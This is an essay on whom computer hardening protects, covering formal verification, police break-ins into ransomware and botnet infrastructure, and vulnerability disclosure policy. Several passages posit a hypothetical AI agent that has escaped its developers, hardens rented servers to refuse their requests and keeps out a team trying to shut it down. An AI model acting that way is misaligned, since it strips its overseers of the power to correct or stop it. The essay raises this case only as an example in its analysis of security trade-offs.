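# Whom hardening protects: secure systems in the hands of defenders, autocracies and rogue AI

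## What hardening is and why it may protect the wrong party

In computer security, hardening means any change that makes a system harder to break into, alter or take over against the will of whoever controls it. Most of it is dull work. An administrator turns off a remote-login service that nobody uses, installs the latest fixes and puts a firewall in front of the machine. A programmer rewrites code that mishandles overlong input. Hospitals, banks and ministries do this all the time, and few people would object.

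But an objection at least two decades old is that a computer's defences work for whoever controls it, which may be a secret police force, a smuggling ring, a hostile army or, most recently, an AI system running outside human control. When one of these hardens its machines, the people it shuts out include detectives, dissidents and engineers with good reasons to get in. It is hard to discuss how often this happens, and how much it matters compared with the ordinary benefits of hardening, without first defining "secure".

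### The basic terms

Definitions of hardening vary in strictness. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a process intended to eliminate a means of attack by patching flaws and turning off nonessential services. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, quotes that definition in *Hardening* (2025) but also counts measures that only reduce the risk. The broader usage seems right, since very few security measures eliminate a means of attack. MITRE's *Harden*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, gives the aim as raising the opportunity cost of breaking in, and its 55 techniques include measures as basic as passwords.

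The controller is whoever actually decides what a system may do, whether or not they own it or hold it lawfully. A leasing firm may own a company laptop and an employee may type on it, but the IT department controls it because it can lock or wipe the machine remotely. A thief who gets past all the locks becomes the controller.

"Trusted computing", a PC design that Microsoft, Intel and other firms were promoting in the early 2000s, was a more dramatic case of owners not controlling their own machines. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, explained that a music company could use it to sell a CD that would play only three times. The company would control what the player did, even though the buyer owned the disc and the PC. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, likewise complained in *Trusted Computing* (2003)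 that the design gave users security but also let third parties enforce rules against those users' wishes.

A security policy is a set of rules about who may read, change or run what on a system, such as "only payroll staff may open the salary file". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference for people who write internet standards, defines a security violation as an act or event that breaches the policy, and an intrusion as gaining or attempting access without authorization. Under these definitions, a break-in that saves lives is still a violation. Shirey also tells writers not to define a security incident as an "adverse event", because an incident can occur without doing any harm.

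A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its security policy. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, adds that the policy may be implicit, so a rule such as keeping strangers out of the payroll need not be written down. For example, the company BeyondTrust makes software that lets support staff operate other people's computers remotely. An AI research agent discovered that anyone could make this software run operating-system commands without logging in.

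An exploit is a working use of such a flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting the BeyondTrust vulnerability within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven, according to Google research reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They stole data and installed malware. Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws that became public that year. The true share is presumably somewhat higher, since careful intruders go unnoticed.

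A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not know of, so no fix exists. In September 2026 the software company Citrix fixed two in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic, after attackers had started using them. Installing a fix does not necessarily remove attackers who have already got in, as Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant warned NetScaler customers in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Governments collect zero-days too. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, built in part on zero-days.

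### Secure for whom, and against whom?

The word "secure" is incomplete unless one says who is protected and from what. In *The Concept of Security* (1997), the political scientist David Baldwin, writing about states, defined security as a low probability of damage to acquired values. He argued that this definition means little until one specifies whose security it is and which values it covers. Comparing policies also requires specifying how much security, and from what threats. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), the security technologist Bruce Schneier put similar questions to the sellers of computer products. A "secure" operating system is probably not secure against a hand grenade on the processor, a camera behind the keyboard or a spy on the staff, because its designers decided, knowingly or not, which attacks to prevent and which to ignore.

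A complete claim about computer security would have the form "system S is secure for controller C, against attackers of class A, relative to policy P, to some degree." The cases below keep S fixed and vary the other terms.

Three parties could install the same unmodified release of a web server, the software that answers requests from browsers. A hospital could use it to show patients their test results, under a policy that lets patients see only their own records, lets doctors edit records, and denies everyone else access. A secret police force could use it for a database of dissidents that officers may search, but that the people listed may not view or delete their files from. An AI agent that has escaped its developers' control could run it on rented machines to pass instructions to copies of itself. That server would accept only requests carrying the agent's own key, so it would refuse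 requests from the developers.

Now suppose the release has a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the machine by sending a malformed request. An extortion gang could use it to lock the hospital's records, a dissident's friends could use it to copy the police list and warn the people on it, and an emergency team could use it to shut the agent down. Once the maker publishes a fix and all three controllers install it, none of the three groups can get in this way. Each server has become more secure for its controller. The three copies of the program are still identical, but each is configured with its own controller's key, password and list of permissions.

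Although the example is invented, opposing sides do use the same technology. Techdirt's *Snowden And Schneier Point Out Another Reason Not To Undermine Internet Security* reports a conversation with Edward Snowden in which Schneier observed that the US could defend its own radios and attack Soviet ones during the Cold War because the two sides used different radios. Now everybody uses the same routers, browsers and word processors. Anderson had noticed the same thing about trusted computing. An army could use it to stop soldiers sending documents to the press, and a cocaine ring could use it to make a spreadsheet of shipments readable only on five named PCs, and only until the end of the month, when the keys would expire and nobody could open it again.

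It is as hard to tell well-meaning outsiders from malicious ones as it is to tell good controllers from bad ones. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a mask interferes with a face-recognition system in the same way on a protester as on a bank robber. They also discuss membership inference, a technique for testing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A defence against it stops a snoop who might use it to learn something private, but also stops someone who suspects that a face-recognition company took their photograph and might use it to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

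Even in the hospital case, the patients are not the controller. The fix keeps strangers away from their records but doesn't stop the hospital from selling them. Anderson thought that almost all privacy violations came from the abuse of authorised access, which a security policy permits. Patients mostly benefit from hospital security because their interests mostly match the hospital's, but the people in the police files don't share the interests of the police in this way.

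### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the worry looks like this:

1. Hardening narrows what outsiders can make a system do. (Little disputed.)
2. Hardening does not check who the controller is. (Disputed.)
3. Some controllers are dangerous. (Little disputed, except over which ones.)
4. Against a dangerous controller, the outsider who breaks in is the defender. (Disputed.)
5. So hardening sometimes protects the danger.

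Premise 1 holds if it means that hardening makes attacks harder, since an attacker with enough money, an accomplice inside or a hand grenade may still succeed. Premise 3 is easy to accept for smuggling rings and secret police. People disagree a good deal about how likely an AI agent is to hold computers against its developers' will, and how much damage it would do. But the conclusion is only about what sometimes happens, so a single dangerous controller of any kind is enough to support it.

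The claim that hardening works the same whoever controls the system fits software fixes well. It also fits proofs that code meets its specification, which hold whoever runs the code. One reply is that the people who supply hardening can check who will use it. Albert and colleagues want vendors of machine-learning systems to blacklist clients such as governments with poor human rights records, to refuse help with hardening where civil liberties are at risk, and to build in features that log use or disable the tool when there are signs of abuse. Some of this is plausible for a vendor with a contract and a support team, but much less so for a free web server that anyone can download. Albert and colleagues also concede that voluntary practices have struggled to stop the abuse of commercial spyware.

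Trusted computing is a harder case for premise 2, because its design gives control to whoever sets the policy that the hardware enforces. Anderson, admitting to slight exaggeration, imagined a US president with a button that turned off every PC in China. If somebody else held the keys, a dictator's machines would be hard for outsiders to break into but still not fully under the dictator's control. EFF wanted to change the design to give PC owners the final say while keeping the security benefits. This remedy for one misuse of hardening is attractive for private citizens, but a secret police force also owns its PCs and would get the same final say, which would make premise 2 true again.

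Premise 4, that the outsider is the defender, has official support. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do* (2017) that the country's ability to find criminals and hold them accountable relies on exploiting vulnerabilities in the infrastructure those criminals use. Exploits yield evidence of crimes and intelligence about who committed them. Joyce wrote that disclosing every flaw to the vendor would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", and that he knew of no nation that did so. He was defending his own government's practice, so he was hardly neutral, but his statement is fairly direct evidence that governments depend on flaws in other people's systems.

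The trouble with premise 4 is that it assumes one outsider, when there are usually several. Schneier's *Cyberweapons Have No Allegiance* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used packet injection, a method of breaking into computers, under a top-secret program. The Chinese government used it too, criminals had it, and a private company sold it to any government that would pay. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unidentified intruders used an eavesdropping feature that was in phone switches for lawful wiretaps. A hole in the secret police's server that lets in the dissident's friends also lets in a blackmailer who wants the same list. So premise 4 is true of some outsiders, and its weight depends on who gets in first and what they do there.

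The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also needs another assumption. Hardening protects the danger in a given case only if some well-meaning outsider was able and willing to break in through the hole it closed, and had no other way in. Google's figure of one exploited flaw in 431 suggests that most fixes on a dangerous controller's machines don't hinder defenders at all and that a few hinder them a lot. (The figure is weak evidence here, because an intelligence agency's quiet break-ins are the ones least likely to show up in it.) The argument's modest conclusion follows once the assumption is added.

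### Neutral, useless or harmful on balance

People often slide from this modest conclusion to bigger ones. At least three claims are in circulation.

Hardening is neutral in the sense that its effect does not depend on whether the system's controller deserves protection. The web server example supports this for ordinary software, but trusted computing shows that this neutrality can fail when a third party keeps some control over the hardware.

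The worry about hardened autocracies assumes that hardening works, so it doesn't imply that hardening is useless as a defence. That conclusion would contradict premise 1, because a fix that failed to keep the gang out of the hospital would also fail to keep the dissident's friends out of the police database.

Let B be the harm that hardening prevents, across all systems, by keeping malicious intruders out. Let L be the good that defenders would have done by breaking into dangerous systems and now cannot do. Hardening is harmful on balance only if L is greater than B. The five steps show, at most, that L is greater than zero. A list of alarming cases cannot establish that L is greater than B without some estimate of B.

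Schneier accepts that hardening protects good and bad users alike, but he doesn't think it is harmful on balance. Shared infrastructure, he writes, is secure for everyone or insecure for everyone, and a backdoor that lets the US government spy on its enemies also lets the Chinese government spy on its dissidents. He concludes that we have to choose security, as long as, among other conditions, the beneficial uses of computers outweigh the harmful ones. He asserts that they do without measuring either. His argument also depends on the infrastructure being shared. When a dictatorship or an AI agent hardens software that only it uses, no hospital gets safer, so the case for accepting the harm is weaker. Joyce doesn't think hardening is harmful on balance either. He calls it irresponsible to withhold every vulnerability for operations, and wants officials to weigh each one.

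Anderson comes closest to the claim of harm, though only about trusted computing and partly through a different mechanism. He suggests that making something slightly less dangerous, or making it look so, can lead people to use it more often or more carelessly, enough to increase total harm. The classic example, he says, is that Volvo drivers have more accidents. On that view, a medical insurer with officially "trusted" computers would sell patients' data more widely. This would lower B even without a dictator. But the argument is an analogy, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

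Who gains most from the next round of hardening also matters. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI help with secure code, configuration and patches will do more for small, lower-profile organisations, which often include providers of critical infrastructure, than for major providers that already employ skilled security teams. If so, a small clinic should gain more than a large technology company, which raises B. A less welcome consequence is that a provincial police force that could never afford good security engineers should also gain more.

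## Formal verification: what is proved and who chooses it

A patch usually fixes one vulnerability. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of vulnerabilities at once by producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The specification states exactly what the program must and must not do, and somebody has to write it. For decades, verification took so much expert labour that few organisations used it. AI is now greatly reducing that labour, which makes the worry about secure systems under dangerous control more pressing. With a sound proof, the secret police can rule out bugs that their testers might miss and a dissident's friends might find.

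### From specification to proof

Take a small program, a file store that lets people open files for writing. An engineer who wants to verify it starts with the specification. Call the users and programs "subjects" and the files "objects". Let P be the policy table, a set of pairs (s, o) meaning that subject s may write to object o. Let W be the set of pairs for which a write is going on now. The specification could be a single line:

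for all s and o: if (s, o) ∈ W, then (s, o) ∈ P

Every write a subject makes to an object is one the policy permits (W ⊆ P). This is an invariant, a statement that has to stay true in every state the program can reach.

Next, the engineer models the program as a starting state and a list of events that change it. *AstraVer Toolset. Deductive verification of Linux kernel modules and security policy models*, from the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for system programming (ISP RAS), describes one language for doing this, Event-B. Each event in Event-B has guards, which are the conditions under which it can happen, and actions, which are the changes it makes. In the file store, W starts empty. The event "open" has the guard (s, o) ∈ P, and its action adds (s, o) to W. The event "close" removes a pair from W.

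A tool then generates the proof obligations, the statements that together guarantee the invariant. Here there are three:

- At the start: ∅ ⊆ P.
- After "open": if W ⊆ P and (s, o) ∈ P, then W ∪ {(s, o)} ⊆ P.
- After "close": if W ⊆ P, then W \ {(s, o)} ⊆ P.

In practice, automatic provers prove most obligations, and an engineer guides an interactive prover through the rest. These three are easy. The store satisfies the policy at the start and no event can change that, so it always satisfies the policy. If the programmer had forgotten the guard on "open", the second obligation would lack the condition (s, o) ∈ P, and no prover could prove it.

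So far the proof covers only a model. To extend it to the real code, engineers annotate each function with what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Another tool then turns the annotated code into formulas for the provers.

The last step is to list the assumptions, for example that the processor carries out its instructions correctly and that no other program can alter P. The parts of a system that must work correctly for the policy to hold are its trusted computing base. They are "trusted" in the sense that a fault in any of them can defeat the policy. The term has little to do with the "trusted computing" PCs that Anderson criticised.

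### Swapping the policy table

The three obligations don't depend on which pairs are in P. Suppose a newspaper runs the file store, with a table that lets reporters and editors write to articles. A censor takes over the building and installs a table whose only entries are (censor, article) pairs. Reporters can no longer correct their own stories, and the censor can rewrite all of them. The policy still permits every write the store performs, and the old proof holds unchanged because it covers every possible P. A jailer could use the same store for release dates, with a table that lets warders edit them and shuts out the prisoners' lawyers.

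However, the invariant fails if a reporter has an article open when the censor changes the table, because W then contains a pair that the new P lacks. A careful engineer would add an event that installs the new table P′ and at the same moment replaces W with W ∩ P′, which closes every write that the new table forbids. The extra obligation, W ∩ P′ ⊆ P′, is trivially true, so the censor now has a proof that reporters lose access the moment the table changes.

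An engineer could also add to the specification a requirement that every author may always edit their own article, and the prover would then reject the censor's table. But a censor with the source code can delete the requirement and run the prover again. Protections for people other than the controller only bind a controller who can't edit the specification or replace the program.

### seL4 and the helicopter

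The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, and a microkernel is a small one that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always follow an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Their proof connects three layers: the abstract specification, a more detailed one that they generated from a prototype, and the C code. They proved that each lower layer refines the one above it, which roughly means that it never does anything the higher one rules out. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

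Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the binary code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. They also proved that the kernel enforces access control correctly. According to system-knowledge.pages.dev's *seL4*, the original verification took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of C.

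seL4's designers deliberately left memory-allocation policy to programs outside the kernel, so Klein and colleagues had to prove only "that the mechanism works, not that the user-level policy makes sense". Similarly, seL4 grants access through capabilities, tokens that let a program use a particular object, but whoever builds the system decides which tokens each program starts with.

Attackers can test the assumptions behind a proof, which the proof itself cannot do. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA used formal methods to build flight-control software for an unmanned helicopter, then invited expert hackers to break in. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that they tried repeatedly and never gained unauthorised control. It calls this unusual because experienced hackers with direct, privileged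 access to software almost always find a way in.

One team's failure is weaker evidence than a proof, but it is evidence about things the proof assumes. The result also concerns only "unauthorised" control, and the software would have obeyed anyone with the operators' own codes. If a hostile army had owned the helicopter, the same software would have kept out a team trying to ground it.

### Russian and Chinese systems

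Formal verification is also used outside the West. The special edition of Astra Linux, an operating system from the Russian company RusBITech-Astra, is certified by FSTEC, the Russian agency that sets information-security requirements. Khoroshilov's *Proving sequential properties of unmodified Linux kernel code* describes the edition's access policy. A process (a running program) may read a file only if its secrecy label is at least as high as the file's, and may write to it only if the two labels are equal. This stops a process with a secret label from copying secrets into a public file. A process also can't write to a file whose integrity level is higher than its own. The policy took up about 150 pages of mathematics. Its version in Event-B, a formal modelling language, has 4,393 lines, with 75 events, 248 invariants and 2,962 proof obligations, compared with one invariant and three proof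 obligations for the original file store.

Three of the system's developers give the integrity rule in symbols in a more recent model. In Девянин, Жиляков and Смирнов (2025), in *Тестирование подсистемы безопасности ОС Astra Linux*, a process s may have a file f open for writing only if

I(f) ⊆ I(s) and L(f) ≤ L(s)

where I is a set of integrity categories and L is a number from −128 to 127. This has the same form as W ⊆ P, except that the system works out the permitted pairs from labels instead of looking them up in a table. Whoever assigns the labels sets the policy. The rule for reading secret files has exceptions written into it. A process with a special privilege can ignore the labels, and so can the root account (the administrator's) when it runs at the highest integrity level. The developers proved that the model always obeys its invariants, exceptions included, so an administrator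 who reads every file in the system violates nothing.

It is less clear how much of the running system has been formally verified. ISP RAS's *Astraver Verification Toolset* reports successful verification of both the policy model and the source code of the access-control mechanisms. But the project Khoroshilov describes covered a security module of about 3,000 lines. It assumed that the core of the Linux kernel, which is thousands of times larger, works correctly, and it left out data that several processes use at once. For current releases, Девянин and colleagues describe tests that record what the real system does and check whether the model would have allowed it. They cut the category lists from 32 and 64 bits to 8 to keep the testing manageable, and like any testing, it can miss errors. The FSTEC certificate therefore means that a Russian regulator accepted this evidence, but an intruder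 might still succeed by exploiting a flaw elsewhere in the Linux kernel, where new flaws are found often.

KasperskyOS, from the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, avoids part of this problem because it is built on a microkernel. Programs reach its files and devices through components that need not belong to the trusted computing base, whereas the usual models of integrity control assume that such components are trusted. *Formal verification of a mandatory integrity control model* (Burenkov, 2020) presents a model that drops this assumption and proves the model's properties in Event-B. The proof covers the design, and a separate one would be needed to show that the shipped code follows it.

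The evidence for HongMeng, the kernel that the Chinese company Huawei makes for phones and other devices, is a security certification. In July 2023 TÜV Rheinland (2023) certified it at EAL6+ under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, with levels from 1 to 7. Huawei (2023) called EAL6+ the highest level available for general-purpose kernels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy, but no proof that the code obeys it.

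The evaluators mostly ran tests. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report HongMeng Kernel V100R006C00SPC020B030*, reports that a laboratory in Delft repeated all of Huawei's tests on one type of Huawei chip and then spent ten weeks on its own testing. This included 1,200 hours of fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerability. The certificate covers a single version and assumes that something else starts the device securely. TÜV Rheinland states that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. So a buyer learns that skilled people failed to break this version in ten weeks in 2023. AI systems have since become very good at finding flaws, and Ton advises customers to set a date for reassessment as attack methods develop.

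The three cases show that engineers in Russia and China can already do this work, partly with European help. AstraVer, which is free, builds on the French tools Frama-C and Why3. Rodin, which checks the Event-B models, came from ETH Zurich, two British universities and two companies. Any plan to limit who receives hardening tools would come too late to restrict these tools. The cases don't show that a secret police database runs on verified code. Kaspersky and Huawei sell to ordinary customers, who benefit when strangers can't break into their devices.

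### Proofs for 123 public libraries

The labour was the main obstacle, and it is shrinking fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use for tasks such as decoding images. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

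Claude started from the existing fuzz tests and turned them into specifications, such as that no input up to a set size can crash the program with a memory error. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that it then wrote proofs for 239 entry points (places where a program can call the library), and that a separate tool called Rocq checked them. Some proofs failed at first because the code was wrong. One flaw in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of random testing had missed it. Claude repaired the code and proved the new version.

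People won't read 1.5 million lines of proof per library, and they don't need to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. A proof checker, which is a small program, rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. People still need to read the specifications, because a checker can't determine whether a specification describes the right behavior.

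The results cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, running on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the machine code on those devices, although repairs to the source code still apply there.

Because the libraries are open source, the hospital, the secret police and the escaped AI agent can all download the same repaired image decoder. But a controller benefits only after installing it, and publishing a repair also shows attackers where the old flaw was, which they can exploit quickly, as with BeyondTrust. A hospital that updates once a month could therefore be worse off for a while than before the repair was published, while a well-run police unit that updates overnight is already better off.

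Over the longer term, the low cost of proofs probably matters more. Astra Linux had the help of a national academy of sciences before proofs became cheap, whereas a clinic had no realistic way to pay for them. Free, formally verified libraries should therefore help the clinic more than they help a rich state, which is a reason to publish them. But cheap proofs also let a dangerous controller verify software that only it uses.

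### Getting past a proof

Attackers can still get into a system with a correct proof in several ways, starting with gaps in the specification. The file store's rule, W ⊆ P, doesn't restrict reading, so a thief could copy every file without breaking it. A store that refused all writes would also satisfy the rule, since W would always be empty. Before an application can be verified, someone must specify how it should behave, as Metz points out in a *Cyber Defence* report on AI verification companies, and designers can't anticipate everything people will do with it.

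A specification can also contradict itself, which is worse, because anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that a faulty program is correct. Khoroshilov gives an example from a published collection of model specifications. Count(m, n) is the number of times some value occurs in a list from position m up to, but not including, position n. Under one rule, the count is 0 whenever n ≤ m. Under another, if position n holds the value, then Count(m, n + 1) = Count(m, n) + 1. The second rule lacked the condition n ≥ m, so it also applies when m = 0 and n = −1 if the memory cell just before the list happens to hold the value. In that case, Count(0, 0) and Count(0, −1) are both 0 by the first rule, but Count(0, 0) = Count(0, −1) + 1 by the second, which gives 0 = 1.

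Attackers can also exploit the hardware. Repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits stores a permission, a verified kernel will enforce the altered permission. The seL4 project says the assumptions behind its proof are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof itself.

Attackers can also go through a part that nobody verified. In April 2026 KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, lost $292 million although every component that auditors had examined on the blockchain behaved exactly as specified. The compromise was in the systems around them, according to Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and so has little reason to play down what it can do. (An audit is weaker than a proof, but a proof of the same components wouldn't have helped.)

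Even a complete and correct proof doesn't stop people from stealing credentials or bribing staff. If (officer, file) is in the table, the system will accept any request for the file made with the officer's key, whether it comes from the officer, a blackmailer or the dissident's friends. A clerk who is allowed to read the police list can photograph the screen. Hackers have copied state databases from abroad, but bribing a clerk usually takes money and someone local. If proofs closed the software routes, the outsiders who could still get in would mostly be those with contacts inside. An intelligence service or a gang is more likely to have such contacts than a few volunteers abroad.

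## Criminal networks: the flaws that police and defenders rely on

Police forces and security researchers break into criminals' systems fairly often, and these operations are the best-documented support for premise 4, that the outsider who breaks in can be the defender. They copy the keys that victims need to recover their files, take over the servers that gangs use to control infected computers, or read gang members' messages to each other. Police rarely explain how they got in, so it is less clear how many of these successes needed a flaw that better hardening would have closed.

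### Hive and LockBit

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. The Hive group used it against more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, including hospitals and school districts. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023), the FBI entered Hive's networks in late July 2022, copied its decryption keys and offered them to victims. It disclosed the operation six months later. Engadget reported that more than 300 keys went to organisations Hive was extorting at the time and over 1,000 to earlier victims.

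The department says this spared victims $130 million in ransom, or roughly $100,000 per key. The true saving was probably lower, since some victims would have haggled or refused to pay, but the figure leaves out what a hospital gains by getting its files back sooner. Its announcement doesn't explain how the FBI got in. If the FBI had a password or an informant, patching wouldn't have protected Hive.

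There is more evidence about how police got into LockBit, which Trend Micro calls by far the biggest financially motivated group of 2023. LockBit let affiliates carry out the attacks and kept 20% of each ransom. On the evening of 19 February 2024, its sites stopped responding and returned about an hour later with a police notice. Police recovered around 1,000 decryption keys and seized more than 200 cryptocurrency wallets, according to NetSec.news' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released*. Japan's national police used the keys to build a free recovery tool.

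LockBit's affiliates said the police got in through a flaw in PHP, a programming language widely used on the web, The Stack reported. The flaw had been public since August 2023. In a message that Vulners published in part, LockBit's administrator blamed the failure to update on "personal negligence and irresponsibility", but said the police might have used a zero-day instead. Risky Bulletin reported that security researchers doubted the PHP explanation. The administrator also had a reason to prefer it, since affiliates would presumably worry more about an informer than about an old version of PHP.

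Criminals do spend money on hardening, but many are no better than other organisations at routine maintenance. Barracuda (2024) reports the LockBit administrator's claim that the police got into only the servers running the old version. If that is true, the case is close to a controlled experiment, and a free update would have kept the police out. He then updated the servers and offered a reward for finding a flaw in them. LockBit was already paying outsiders to report flaws, and a researcher quoted by Socket says it paid better than most large organisations. Even so, in May 2025 unknown intruders broke in and published the group's negotiations with victims.

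### Emotet and EncroChat

Emotet was malware that infected PCs and then let other gangs in. In February 2020 its developers changed how it installed itself, and about 37 hours later James Quinn, an analyst at the security company Binary Defense, had a first version of a tool to block it. Quinn developed this into EmoCrash, a small program that used a flaw in Emotet to crash it, whether or not the computer was already infected. The company distributed EmoCrash through national computer emergency teams (The Hacker News, 2020). According to Cyware, the protection lasted from 6 February to 6 August 2020, when Emotet's developers removed the flawed code.

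A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker. Schneier, relaying the original reporting in *Vaccine for Emotet Malware*, notes that Binary Defense had to keep its discovery secret because the maker was the gang. The secrecy left anyone outside the emergency teams' networks unprotected. But leaving the flaw unfixed exposed no hospital or bank, because nobody ran Emotet on purpose, whereas most flaws that governments keep secret are in software that hospitals and banks do run.

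In January 2021 police in several countries seized Emotet's servers and used them to send infected computers an update, which removed the malware that April.

EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to organised crime groups. French investigators hacked its servers in France, according to NL Times' *Over 6,500 arrested since police hacked into EncroChat servers*. England's Court of Appeal concluded in 2021 that the investigators had copied messages from storage on the phones. Police software was running on the phones, so encrypting messages sent between them did not stop police from reading them.

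By June 2023, the EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests, 7,134 years of prison sentences and the seizure or freezing of close to €900 million, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). These are big numbers for one break-in, but they come from the agencies that carried it out, and some of those people would have ended up in prison anyway. Investigators went through 115 million conversations among at least 60,000 users (The Hacker News, 2023). Even if everyone arrested was a user, police had arrested at most 11% of those users. Many of the others were probably criminals too, but some may have had ordinary reasons for wanting a private phone.

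### Conficker's signed updates

Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from November 2008, was much harder to take over. Each day, every infected computer used the date to generate a list of 250 web addresses, which it checked for new instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran of the research institute SRI International reconstructed the method in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009). A coalition of companies and researchers began registering the addresses before the worm's creators could, so infected computers contacted the defenders every day for instructions.

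With many other botnets (networks of infected computers under one controller), the defenders could have replied with a command to uninstall. Conficker, however, installed only updates that carried its authors' digital signature. The scheme was RSA, which uses two public numbers, N and e, and a secret number, d. The authors chose them so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time, gives back the original number. The worm carried N and e. To issue an update, the authors

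- calculated the update's hash h, a number that changes if anyone alters the file, and
- attached the signature s = h^d mod N.

The worm calculated s^e mod N and installed the update only if the answer was h.

As a small example, suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If h = 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the worm's check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches h. Anyone can forge signatures here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11 and the factors make d easy to compute. Later versions of Conficker used an N of 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 digits, which the defenders had no way to factor.

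They therefore held the control channel but could not issue orders through it. They could count the infected machines and warn the owners, who had to clean each machine individually. Microsoft still found the worm on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011. In the terms used here, d was a root key, the secret behind all permission to command the worm. It gave Conficker's creators control of other people's computers.

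Conficker also closed the Windows flaw it had entered through, which kept rival worms out. When cryptographers corrected a bug in the hash function it used, its developers adopted the correction within weeks.

The signatures may have hindered the defenders less than this suggests. The coalition might never have sent a removal command to millions of strangers' PCs, some of them in hospitals, because doing so would have been legally doubtful and could have broken things. The signatures also stopped other criminals, who would have had fewer scruples, from seizing the whole network, much as Microsoft's signatures on Windows updates are meant to stop attackers from passing off their own.

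### Lawful hacking and the decision to disclose

The FBI spent years asking for a law requiring internet services to build in wiretap access. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued that such back doors would make everyone less secure, and that police should instead exploit flaws that already exist. A detective with a warrant would break into one suspect's device without adding a new weakness to anyone else's. Because each break-in takes effort, police could not easily do this to a whole population.

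They also wanted police to report the flaws they find to the maker as a rule, without waiting for the investigation to finish. Police could usually go on using a flaw after reporting it, because makers need time to write a fix and users take longer to install it. Police would therefore need a steady supply of flaws, but not a large stockpile.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for American and British signals intelligence respectively, wanted governments to keep more flaws secret. Fortune (2016) reports their argument that hacking is the only option investigators have left once messages are end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient can read them. "Only" is too strong, since police still have informers and can seize an unlocked phone, though informers would hardly have produced 115 million conversations.

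Until 2010, the NSA's director alone decided which flaws the agency would keep secret, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Under the White House's 2017 charter, a US agency that finds a flaw submits it to the others, and a board votes if they disagree about disclosing it. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw and how much intelligence it could yield. Every year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

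Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the NSA held dozens of undisclosed flaws and was adding fewer than ten a year, IBTimes UK reported. Critics had suspected thousands. The US government has since said that it disclosed 39 flaws to vendors in 2023, but did not say how many it kept.

### What keeping flaws costs the public

Someone else may find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied this risk in 2017 using 207 zero-days from a private supplier they called Busby. The flaws stayed secret for nearly seven years on average, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them per year. The Intercept (2017) reported that Busby's whole collection contained around 230 flaws, about 100 of which were still unknown to the software's makers.

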